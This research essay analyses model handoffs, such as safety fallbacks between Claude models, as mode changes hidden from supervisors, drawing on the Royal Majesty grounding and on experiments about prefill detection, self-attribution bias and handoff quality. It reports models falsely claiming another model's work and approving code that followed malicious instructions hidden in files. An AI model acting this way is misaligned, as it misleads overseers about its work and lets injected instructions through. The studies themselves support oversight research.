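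### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a change of mode soon after the ship left Bermuda.

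The GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals and sent it to the autopilot, which steered along a programmed route. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the antenna cable came loose and the receiver lost the satellite signal, which returned briefly and then disappeared for good. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. These estimates did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

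The receiver had four ways to signal the change, and none of them worked as a warning on this voyage.

| Signal | Intended recipient | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A series of chirps lasting one second in total | Officers | The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the officers probably did not hear it |
| The letters SOL and DR on a small screen | Officers | The officers read positions from the screen but testified that they did not see the letters |
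| A change in the data's status from "valid" to "invalid" | Connected equipment | The autopilot did not check the status |
| A switch that could trigger an external alarm | An alarm chosen by the installer | The installer had not connected one |

The autopilot ignored the status because two manufacturers had made different assumptions. Raytheon, which built the receiver, labelled its data as GPS in both modes and used the status to mark positions that did not come from satellites. STN Atlas, which built the autopilot, assumed that data labelled as GPS always came from satellites. Its designers expected a receiver without a signal to send blank fields or a position that had stopped changing. The industry's data standard had no code for reporting dead reckoning as the receiver's operating mode. The autopilot therefore treated the estimated positions as satellite positions and kept steering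 by them.

To catch bad position data, the autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and would sound a loud alarm if they were more than 200 metres apart. But both devices took their speed and heading from the same instruments. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, the two estimates were almost identical, so the alarm stayed silent while both estimates drifted away from the ship's true position.

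The officers had learned to depend on this alarm. When the GPS signal failed on earlier voyages, the map on the radar display jumped about and the alarm usually sounded. This time the map looked normal, and the error grew slowly. The NTSB estimated that a wind-driven current could have carried the ship about 8 miles off course in 24 hours, and the wind on its large upper structure would have pushed it further.

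The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver. The chart and the electronic map therefore agreed, but neither was an independent check on the other. The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS and Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems, because regular comparisons should have revealed the error.

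More signs of trouble appeared as the ship approached land. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the expected one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but he told the ship's master that they had passed the buoy. The second officer took over at 20:00. He took no action when lookouts reported a yellow light, high red lights on the port side and, later, blue and white water ahead. He did not see the next buoy in the lane either, but he told the master that he had. He later explained that he had checked the GPS and the ship was "on track".

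The depth alarm could have corrected this belief, but somebody had left it at zero, a harbour setting that made it useless at sea. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding. The ship ran aground at 22:25, about 33 hours after the receiver had lost its signal for good.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's inadequate training, flaws in the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. The officers testified that they had seen the letters SOL and DR before and understood them, but the NTSB found that most of them were not fully proficient with the system and had gaps in their knowledge of the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. Better training might have led them to check the receiver. But the main console's display did not change when the source of the positions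 did, so even an officer who understood both modes would have seen no difference there.

After the lookouts' reports, the officers no longer needed to notice the letters on a small indicator in another room, because they had evidence from outside the ship that conflicted with the map. They gave the map more weight, partly because it was detailed and the system behind it had been reliable for more than three years. Mode confusion that begins with a missed signal can therefore persist after better evidence arrives.

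## When a change of model counts as a change of mode

Several researchers have applied the aviation work to AI. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) compares automation surprise in the cockpit with what students experienced when OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, wrote files or sent emails without warning, and calls the two "structurally analogous". *Configuration Work* (2025) draws the same comparison for people who use language models in their jobs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, cites the research on mode error, and *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), a study of coding agents, cites work on mode awareness.

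These comparisons concern agents and models that behave unexpectedly, not one model replacing another. Extending them to model handoffs is a further step. The argument for it here is an analysis of product documentation and the older research, and no experiment has tested it directly. It has four premises:

- The interface stays the same when the model changes.
- The agent's behaviour changes in ways that matter to the task.
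- The observer did not command the change.
- The observer goes on planning by the old behaviour.

Together these describe an indirect mode change that has led to mode confusion. Each premise holds for some observers and fails for others.

### The interface

The controls mostly stay the same, but some change meaning. Claude Code has an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic calibrates the scale separately for each model, so "medium" doesn't mean the same thing on every model. When a session on Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 4.8, it normally keeps its effort level. If the user never changed the setting, Opus 4.8 then runs at "medium", the default for Opus 5.5, instead of its usual "high". This is close to the ambiguous interface on Leveson's list of design flaws.

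A change of model can also bring an old setting back into effect. Claude Code lets users turn off thinking, but Opus 5.5 and the Fable models ignore that setting. Anthropic notes that it applies again when the user switches to a model that accepts it. If this also happens after a safety fallback, as seems likely, a user who turned off thinking months ago could get a substitute model that does no separate reasoning.

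Anthropic's apps do show the change of model. They display a notice, label the reply and move the model picker to the substitute. The premise that the display stays the same is therefore false for a person looking at that screen. But cockpit displays also showed most mode changes, and pilots still missed them. The argument needs only the weaker premise that the same input now leads to different behaviour and the observer may not notice the sign of the change.

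### The behaviour

The clearest change in behaviour comes from a documented rule in Claude Code. A flagged biology request moves an Opus 5.5 session to Opus 5. Opus 5 has no substitute model for biology, so later flagged requests are refused. A researcher could send two similar requests and get an answer to the first and a refusal to the second.

Differences in ability are harder to establish. The substitute may be good enough for the remaining work, as the cheaper models often were in Li and colleagues' tests. Fable 5's lower pass rate on diverted benchmark tasks doesn't establish a difference in ability, because the classifiers chose those tasks, which may have been harder for any model.

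Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of a mode as a set of possible future behaviours also fits language models poorly. Language models generate output probabilistically, so model B might do almost anything model A might do. Either could write a careless login check, for example. The two sets are therefore nearly the same, and almost no handoff would count as a change of mode.

A definition for language models therefore needs probabilities. One way to adapt the original is to let h be the record of the run at the handoff and D an outcome that matters to the observer, such as login code that admits the wrong people. The handoff is a change of mode for that observer if

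|P_A(D | h) − P_B(D | h)| > ε

Here P_A(D | h) is the probability of D if A continues from h, and P_B(D | h) is the probability if B continues, with each model using the part of h it can read. The threshold ε is the smallest difference that would change what the observer does.

Suppose, using invented error rates, that A makes a serious mistake in 1% of steps and B in 4%, and that mistakes are independent. Over the 13 steps that B served in the login example, the chance of at least one serious mistake is about 12% with A and 41% with B. A supervisor who would skip a review at 12% but not at 41% should treat the handoff as a change of mode, while one who reviews every line either way has less reason to.

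### The command

A user or developer has usually agreed to the switch in advance, and one could fairly call that agreement a command. The first time a request would trigger a fallback, Claude Code may prompt the user to choose whether to switch automatically from then on, and it saves the choice. On the API, the developer includes a fallback instruction in each request.

But pilots also program a descent in advance, and Rodriguez and colleagues still count it as an indirect mode change when the automation interrupts that descent by itself. Someone who agreed to a policy in June won't know from that alone that the policy took effect at step 17 of a run in November. And the person who agreed may be the developer, while somebody else supervises the run. A user who chose automatic switching at least knows that it can happen, but still can't tell from that choice when it does.

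Some products let the user command the change. Claude Code's "Ask each time" option pauses the main conversation at a flagged request until the user accepts the substitute model or edits the prompt. OpenAI similarly gives users the option to retry on a faster model.

### The plan

People may not plan around a particular model at all. Someone who couldn't name the model, or who checks everything an agent produces, has no specific expectation that a handoff could violate. This is probably the most serious objection to the whole argument, because mode confusion requires a wrong belief.

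Some users do plan this way, though, and Anthropic encourages them to. It advises users of Fable models to describe the outcome rather than the steps, hand over larger tasks, and leave out reminders to test or check, since Fable verifies its own work with less prompting. If a user follows this advice and a fallback occurs, Opus 4.8 works from a prompt written for Fable, with an oversized task and no reminders to test.

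Yan's study gives some evidence about how people form such expectations. It reconstructs 30 episodes from public bug reports about three coding agents, and uses the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary a person relies on when they let an agent continue without asking again. People based that boundary on documented features, settings, written instructions and the agent's past behaviour. They treated all of these as one boundary, even though past behaviour guarantees nothing.

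In 17 of the 30 episodes, a control existed and worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the person noticed only after the damage. Yan selected cases in which something consequential had gone wrong, so the sample would mostly exclude people who caught a problem early. The study therefore shows that such misplaced reliance occurs but does not measure how often it does.

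Wang and colleagues make a related point about agents that drift from their intended role. Users expect an agent to behave as it did before, and this expectation affects what they stop checking and how long they leave it unattended. If a handoff changes the agent's behaviour, those habits may no longer be safe.

### Hidden from whom

A handoff is hidden from an observer if the observer receives nothing unprompted that identifies the change in time for the next decision it affects. For example, if a notice appears at 3 a.m. and the agent publishes its code at 4 a.m., the handoff is hidden from a supervisor who sleeps through both, even though the supervisor can read the notice in the morning.

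Under this definition, whether a handoff is hidden depends on the information an observer receives, and mode confusion depends on what the observer believes. A supervisor who gets no notice of a switch but assumes one is likely may not be confused, and a supervisor who overlooks a notice may still be confused.

The table applies the definition to safety fallbacks on Anthropic's models.

| Observer | Told by default | Can look up | Not clearly documented |
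|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving model | The conversation so far, without the first model's reasoning | Files and change history, if it has the tools | Whether it can read the marker that records the switch |
| Orchestrator or parent agent | The orchestrator gets the serving model's name with each reply; a parent agent gets its subagent's final report | The orchestrator can read a record of every attempt, including steps that sticky routing sent to the substitute | Whether a parent agent also learns which model wrote the report |
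| Human supervisor | A notice and a label in Anthropic's apps; elsewhere, whatever the developer chose to show | The model picker and the transcript | Whether Claude Code shows a notice when only a subagent switches |
| Later investigator | Nothing | Whatever the orchestrator saved; Inspect, the testing tool from UK AISI, keeps both model names | Whether the reason for the switch survives: UK AISI says that the API omits it, but Anthropic now lists a field for it |

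The orchestrator gets the most information. In applications built on Claude Code, when a refusal leads to a retry on a substitute model, the software receives a message that names both models. But software has to check for such information. Anthropic warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it.

### Hard cases

The simplest hard case is a notice that appears on the supervisor's screen in time but goes unread. The handoff is not hidden, but the supervisor may still be confused. The officers of the Royal Majesty were in a similar position, since the screen they checked every hour showed the letters for dead reckoning. Adding another notice may do little for someone who already ignores the existing one. Even a supervisor who reads the notice may have only partial mode awareness, because they can't tell from the name "Opus 4.8" what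 the agent will now do worse.

Even if B writes exactly what A would have written at step 17, the mode may have changed, because a mode concerns future behaviour and B still has 12 steps to go. If B were as likely as A to produce each outcome that matters over the rest of the run, the handoff would not change the mode. Nobody can know at step 17 whether that is true, so the supervisor has to judge from how the two models performed on earlier work.

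A subagent can switch models without its parent's knowledge. In Claude Code, a subagent never pauses to ask about a switch. With automatic switching on, it continues on the substitute model, while the session's model stays the same and the model picker correctly shows it. With "Ask each time", the subagent now fails and the parent receives an error. Before version 2.1.318, however, the subagent switched whichever option the user had chosen. Users who had chosen "Ask each time" could reasonably have believed that no switch would happen without a prompt. In Yan's 17 episodes, too, the control covered less than the person thought.

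A parent agent has planned for the wrong mode if it gives a substitute model's report the same weight as reports from a stronger model, but would have checked the report if the handoff had been disclosed. This holds whether or not an agent can be "confused" in the way a person can, which is debatable.

The weights behind a model name (the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour) can also change while the name stays the same. In Claude Code, names such as "opus" and "haiku" refer to a recommended version that changes over time, so a session saved on Haiku 4.5 with the setting "haiku" can resume on Haiku 5.5. When this happens halfway through a task, it is a model handoff, even though no classifier was involved and the setting has not changed.

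The newer model is probably better, but an improvement can still mislead someone who plans around the old behaviour. Anthropic advises people who move from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 not to keep their old effort setting, since Opus 5.5 tends to think more at any given level. Users can avoid this kind of change by choosing a full version name. A full version name would not have helped with the safeguard Fable 5 had at launch, which could weaken the model's answers without changing its name.

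The mode can also change when the weights stay the same but the filters become stricter. Anthropic gives some verified organisations access to Opus 5 with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, so two companies can send Opus 5 the same security request and one may get an answer from Opus 5 and the other from Opus 4.8. If a company lost this access mid-run, the agent's likely behaviour would change at once, but the model's name would stay the same until a classifier flagged something.

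So a change of model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of mode. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' argument, based on their incidents, that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how people have configured it. A supervisor who tracks only the model's name will miss some mode changes and worry about some model changes that don't affect the mode.

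### Where the analogy weakens

Cockpit modes have specified behaviour. A pilot can learn that Open Descent puts the engines at idle on every flight. No manual describes what Opus 4.8 will do with a particular login library. Developers can only predict it from test scores and experience with other tasks, so the difference between two models is statistical.

This also makes a handoff hard to detect from the agent's behaviour. With the invented error rates above, B would complete its 13 steps without a serious mistake about 59% of the time, so the absence of serious mistakes is poor evidence that A is still running. A single mistake also doesn't prove that B has taken over.

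Practice may not help as much as it does in a cockpit. *Configuration Work* reports that language models kept surprising people even after repeated use, and that participants did not develop what they would call expertise. The study is from 2025, and people may find newer models more predictable. People can also learn some of what changes in a handoff, including the rules about refusals and effort levels. The analogy with cockpit modes is strong for those rules but much weaker for the models' skill.

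Another difference, as Wang and colleagues point out, is that the older research dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas agents take open-ended tasks from ordinary users. A pilot who loses track of a mode can often check the display again, but an agent's user may find that the agent has already deleted the files. *Assistant or Actor?* adds that a general-purpose agent's behaviour is harder to anticipate than that of cockpit automation because the agent can take a wider range of actions.

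Switching back to the original model also doesn't restore the original situation. When A resumes at step 30 of the login example, it continues from code that B wrote and a summary of B's work, so it may behave quite differently than it would have without the interruption. Telling the supervisor only that A is back could therefore be misleading.

The largest difference is that the receiving model can be mistaken about what has happened, because it has to infer from text what "it" did earlier. The Royal Majesty's autopilot steered by bad positions, but it had no account of who had steered before it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) documents a more basic form of the problem, in which models identified themselves as other models or claimed those models' abilities. Newer models may do this less often, but a supervisor who suspects a switch will still get much better evidence from the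 model field returned with a reply than from asking the agent which model it is.

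## What the receiving model can know about the steps it inherits

At step 17 of the login example, model B receives model A's 16 steps labeled "assistant," just as B's own steps would be, without A's name or reasoning. B could take the missing reasoning as a clue, since its own earlier steps would normally include it. But developers can turn reasoning off or remove it from the record, so its absence is weak evidence of a handoff.

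Anthropic does not document any notice of the handoff to the fallback model, and no other vendor appears to document one for a safety fallback. The marker that names both models is part of the reply, so it doesn't exist when B starts on step 17. From step 18, the orchestrator sends the marker back with the conversation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether B can read it.

A developer can't easily add a notice at step 17, because the fallback instruction can change only a few settings for B's attempt, such as the maximum reply length. If the developer's instructions tell the model it is Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 receives that sentence too. Developers who write their own retry could add a notice, and any orchestrator could add one from step 18, once B's name has appeared in a reply.

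Some products do tell a model that it is taking over after other kinds of switch. When a user of the coding agent Cursor picks a different model in the middle of a conversation, Cursor adds instructions telling the new model that it is taking over from another one and steering it away from tools that appear in the history but that it doesn't have, according to Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness*. Codex does something similar after compaction. *reverse engineering / codex cli / context compaction*, a third-party analysis of its code, reports that the summary comes with a line that begins "Another language model started to solve this problem". The line is a fixed template, so a model that wrote the summary itself presumably gets it too and would then mistake its own work for another model's.

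### Recognising its own text

B would need a notice less if models could recognise their own writing. Early findings conflicted. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found some ability to do this, while Davidson and colleagues found that models picked the answer they considered best, regardless of who wrote it. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites Ackerman and colleagues, who found that a small Llama model trained for chat succeeded at recognising its own writing, while the version without that training did poorly.

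Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, ran a larger test and got mostly negative results. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and then every model judged all the texts. When asked whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their picks were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of those texts.

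Direct questions may miss some of what a model registers, however. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions instead:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

p(v) is the probability the model gives to v as the next token (a short piece of text), and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then processed all five sets of answers, with the answers placed in the assistant role. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

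The same researchers found that explicit reports work differently. They asked a Llama model to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and asked whether somebody had supplied the opening. It answered yes. When they replaced its internal record of the prompt with one from a prompt that asked about haggis, it stopped reporting the insertion. It seems to have compared the answer with what it would have intended to say. If B works the same way, it might notice only those of A's steps that it would have done differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose context mixes a model's own text with files and tool results, and the models they tested were much less capable than frontier models.

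### Detecting inserted turns

Safety researchers often put text in the assistant role that the model did not write, which they call prefilling. A handoff also gives B assistant text it did not write, though nobody is trying to fool it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such text. They collected simple preference questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text in favour of the other option and asked the model whether all the earlier text was its own.

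Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions and never denied writing text that was its own. The rate was lowest for a complete earlier turn, the closest match to a handoff. These rates depend heavily on how the model is asked. When it could reason before answering, or got an explanation of how prefilling works, its accuracy on complete turns rose from near chance to around 70%.

The researchers also used coding runs, which are closer to the login example. They had six models work on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, then showed models these runs and asked who had written them. Each score below is the average of the percentage of its own runs that a model claimed and the percentage of other models' runs that it said it had not written, so guessing gives about 50%.

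| Model | Asked if the messages were its own or inserted | Asked with no mention of insertion | Told in detail how insertion works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 77.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 42.2% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 55.0% | 46.2% |

A fourth wording, which asked for careful reasoning first, raised Opus 4.6 to 78.0% but left Opus 4.5 at 52.2%. Scores that change this much with the wording are weak evidence of a stable ability. When testing Claude models, the researchers also excluded runs by other Claude models because the texts are so similar. Anthropic's safety fallbacks switch from one Claude model to another, so the scores probably overstate how well B would do.

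Some correct answers also relied on the wrong evidence. The testing software had left hidden tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason to think it hadn't written the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini claimed a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

All of these results come from asking the models directly. In another experiment, 14 models simply continued conversations in which the researchers had replaced one assistant turn, and every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. That includes Opus 4.6, the best detector when asked, which gave a replaced turn a higher suspicion score than an original one about 80% of the time. Nobody normally asks an agent about tampering in the middle of a task, so B would most likely just carry on.

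A model can also abandon an inherited position without realising it was inherited. With a complete inserted turn, Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of trials, sometimes describing the change as second thoughts about its own first answer. If B dropped one of A's decisions this way, the record would read as though one model had changed its mind.

### Judging inherited work

B might judge A's steps leniently because they look like its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of leniency in ten models. Each model was shown the same action either as something from the user in a new conversation or as something it had just done in the assistant role. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct in the assistant role. In one setting, the assistant role made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions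 hidden in the files.

A model's leniency toward code in its earlier turns depends mostly on whether it actually wrote that code. GPT-5 wrote fixes for SWE-bench issues and then rated them. It scored a working fix above a failing one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 92% of the time when the fix appeared in its own previous turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes as if Claude had written them, the figure stayed at 99%. B is in roughly the same position at step 17, so it may well review A's code almost as strictly as code it knew another model had written.

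This calls for caution. In a set of 200 computer-use scenarios that included phishing emails, models did show leniency towards some actions they hadn't taken. Khullar and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that models favour text from related models, so one Claude model might judge another more leniently than Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5. They did not study long agent runs or compaction, so their experiment is weak evidence about step 30, where A returns to a summary of B's work.

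### Asking the model which model it is

Models still misidentify themselves, a problem that *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* documented in 2024. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. The leading companies' reasoning models do better. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four of them, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though none gave its exact model name.

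A model's family name is not enough to reveal a safety fallback, because Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.8 can both truthfully answer "Claude". Models may also know little about their own release. In *Know Thyself?*, GPT-5 said it could not have written one text because GPT-5 had not been released yet.

An outside observer can do much better by comparing behaviour. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies a model by comparing its one-word answers to requests such as "Name a fruit" with counts of how each of 94 models usually replies. With forty answers, this method picked the exact model 92.5% of the time. So a model can have a recognisable pattern of answers even if it can't say which model it is.

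### Step 17 from B's position

To see what a notice would add, suppose the upgrade replaces an old password-checking function that five parts of the website use. By step 16, A has moved four of them to the new function but left the fifth, the account recovery page, because some old accounts store passwords in a format only the old function can read. A worked this out in its reasoning at step 9 but never put it in a message.

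| What B gets | What B can infer | What B still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The record, with no notice | The job looks four-fifths done, so the next step is to change the recovery page | Any sign that A left the page alone on purpose |
| A notice that another model took steps 1–16 | There may be a reason that isn't in the record | The reason |
| A summary from A that includes the reason | The recovery page has to keep the old function for now | Proof that the summary is correct and complete |

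Without a notice, B could still find the problem by looking at how the website stores passwords. But it has little reason to look, and if the tests don't include an old account, they will pass after the wrong change. A notice gives B a reason to look, but B can't tell from it where to look, or whether A left the page unchanged on purpose, overlooked it or hadn't reached it yet.

The summary is the most useful of the three and the hardest to get. The classifier that just stopped A would probably stop it again, because a request for a summary would contain the same security notice unless the orchestrator removed it first. B could write the summary, but only from the visible record, which doesn't contain the reason. Even a summary written by the first model may be incomplete. Heule and Katz warn that a summary made at the switch can lose important details if the user is deep into a complex task.

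A would therefore have to leave notes as it works, before anyone knows a handoff is coming. Anthropic allows requests for a short explanation or a summary of actions, but a request for a running log of the model's reasoning can itself lead to a refusal. The developer could ask A to state briefly why it is leaving something unchanged, which would have been enough here.

### Whether to tell the receiving model

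The best argument for a notice is that B is otherwise mistaken about its own past. It may act as if it had a complete view of the code at step 9, or report at the end that it ran tests that A ran. Cursor's notice is also meant to prevent calls to missing tools, but that matters less in a safety fallback, where the orchestrator sends B the same tool list it sent A.

The argument against a notice is that it may change B's behaviour in unwanted ways, and there is some evidence for this. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance that some of its earlier text might not be its own. With the warning, the model detected 24 to 28 percentage points more of the insertions that argued against its preferences, and it moved away from the inserted position more often, by 17 to 45 points. But it also wrongly moved away from complete, unaltered earlier turns 12% of the time, up from 1% without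 the warning.

Resisting inherited text is good if an attacker wrote it. After a downshift, though, the inherited work comes from the more capable model, so B could easily make the result worse by second-guessing more of it. The warning in the experiment described insertion as an attack, and the task was to choose between everyday preferences, so a neutral notice in a coding run might have a much smaller effect.

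A notice probably wouldn't make B a stricter reviewer either. Khullar and colleagues varied the stated author of the same code, and a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. For a careful check of A's work, their results favour showing the code to a model in a new conversation.

Other objections are still guesses. B might waste steps rechecking sound work, or refuse harmless requests because it has learned that a classifier stopped the previous model. A notice such as "you have taken over from model A" can also go out of date, as it would once A returns at step 30. Wording such as "model A took steps 1 to 16" avoids this problem because it stays true.

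Cursor uses such a notice in its product, but Heule and Katz give no figures for its effect, and none of these experiments compares a safety fallback with and without one. A fairly simple test would be to start B many times from the same step 17 with no notice, with a neutral notice, and with A's reasons, and count how often the recovery page still works. Until somebody runs it, short notes from A about its decisions look like the safer choice, because they give B the missing facts without suggesting that it should distrust the rest.

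## How a handoff affects quality and the spread of errors

Model B starts step 17 without A's reasoning and probably without being told that another model took the first 16 steps. The team cares whether the login code works at the end. In 2026, several research groups tested something similar by stopping one model partway through a task, letting another continue, and scoring the result. They did not study safety fallbacks, and only some of their findings apply here.

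### Switching models halfway through a coding task

The largest of these experiments is *The Handoff Tax*, by researchers at Amazon Web Services. It used two pairs of models, each with a cheaper, less capable model and a more expensive, more capable one: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The tasks were the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench that runs tests to decide whether a fix works. The researchers switched models in both directions, at seven points in the run, and passed on the work in four ways:

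- the full trajectory, including the first model's reasoning
- a summary by the outgoing model
- a summary by the incoming model
- no trajectory at all

The receiver also always got the files as the first model had left them. That makes 56 kinds of handoff for each pair, plus two runs in which one model did the whole task. With 500 tasks and two pairs, there are 58,000 runs in total.

The researchers based the switch point on how many steps the starting model usually takes alone, rather than on a fixed step number, because Haiku takes about 80 steps for work that Opus finishes in about 30. They measured this for easy, medium and hard tasks, and switched at points between the 5th and 50th percentiles. On medium tasks, for example, Opus handed over after 8 to 23 steps. If the starting model finished before the switch point, no handoff occurred, so the researchers left that task out of both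 the comparison and the single-model scores. This is why Haiku's solo score differs between the two handoff directions.

Their main measure is quality recovery, the share of the gap between the two models that a handoff closes. For a handoff method m at switch point K, it is

QRec(m, K) = 100 × (R_m(K) − R_LC(K)) / (R_HC(K) − R_LC(K))

R_m is the pass rate with the handoff, R_LC is that of the less capable model alone, and R_HC is that of the more capable model alone. A score of 0 means the handoff did no better than the weaker model, and 100 means it did as well as the stronger one.

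When Haiku passed its full trajectory to Opus, the pair solved 69.2% of the tasks. Haiku alone solved 60.7% and Opus alone 79.2%, so the recovery is 100 × (69.2 − 60.7) / (79.2 − 60.7), or about 46%. The published figure is 47% because the researchers calculate recovery at each of the seven switch points and then average the results, whereas this calculation uses pass rates that are already averages.

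| What the receiver got besides the files | Claude escalation | GPT escalation | Claude downshift | GPT downshift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the outgoing model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the incoming model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No trajectory | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

Switching to a better model and giving it the full trajectory closed less than half of the gap in both model pairs. With the Claude models, this cost $1.61 per task, while discarding Haiku's work at the switch point and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90 and solved more tasks.

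Compared with passing on the full trajectory, dropping it raised the pass rate after an escalation by 3.1 percentage points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT, but lowered it after a downshift by 4.7 and 5.6 points, respectively. The 95% confidence intervals for all four differences exclude zero. A stronger model's trajectory seems to guide a weaker receiver, while a weaker model's trajectory seems to hinder a stronger one.

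This pattern may be specific to work such as coding. In a web research test with the GPT models, escalating with the full trajectory closed 95.8% of the gap, and downshifting closed 56.7%. The stronger model could probably still use the facts that the weaker one had found.

The coding comparison also varied what the researchers told the receiver about the handoff. They never told a receiver with the full trajectory that the model had changed, but they told receivers in the other three conditions that a previous agent had worked on the task. That message could account for part of any change in results from dropping the trajectory. A side experiment tested the effect of a notice alone for escalation from Haiku to Opus. When Opus got the full trajectory and a notice that a different model had produced it, the pass rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%. That is a small difference for an experiment with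 one run per task, and dropping the trajectory still did better, at 72.1%. The researchers did not repeat this test with the GPT models or for downshifts, so it doesn't show what a notice would do for a model in B's position.

### What the record is worth to the next model

After a downshift without the trajectory, the receiver also needed more steps. Haiku took 1.6 times as many as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as with Sol's. On easy tasks, Haiku did slightly worse with Opus's unexplained edits (72.8%) than alone (about 75%). The difference is too small to rely on, but it suggests that a better model's half-finished work can be of little use to a receiver that isn't given its purpose.

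In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) directly measured how much extra work this rediscovery takes. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, started 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They froze the files at up to three points in each run: after the first edit to the source code, after the first test result, and after the first edit that followed a failed test. Another model continued from each of the 181 resulting handoff points with the files alone, a full log of the earlier work, or one of two kinds of notes. The table compares the files alone with the full log. An event is an action by the model or a result from a tool.

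| Receiver | Median events, files alone | Median events, full log | Solved, files alone | Solved, full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99 | 41 | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49 | 21 | 42.5% | 49.2% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 175 | 73 | 34.3% | 49.2% |

Notes saved less effort than the log did, cutting events by 20% to 46%, and clearly raised the number of solved tasks only for Devstral. But they were about a ninth as long as the log at the start of the run, which matters when the context window is nearly full. In one task, the receiver succeeded only with notes under fixed headings, which listed the bug, the relevant test and what was still uncertain about the partial fix. In another, notes under the same headings left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the receiver failed, although it succeeded with the full log and with a free-form summary.

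At 61 of the handoff points, the first model had already solved the task, so the receiver only had to leave the solution intact. Devstral did so 77.0% of the time when it had only the files, and 93% to 98% of the time when it also had the log or either kind of notes.

The record helped in these handoffs but hurt in the escalation results. This may be because KC and Budathoki's receivers were all about the same size as the first model, so none was much stronger. Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks from the files alone, gained the most from the log. That fits the idea that a record helps when it comes from a model at least as good as the receiver.

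Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found more support for this idea in *New Model, Old Habits*, where they changed models between the sessions of a longer project, such as a series of purchases in which each item had to fit the previous ones. The more the first model outperformed the receiver when each worked alone, the more its history helped, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was still 0.91 among runs whose earlier sessions had the same pattern of successes and failures, so the benefit doesn't come only from the first model getting more answers right.

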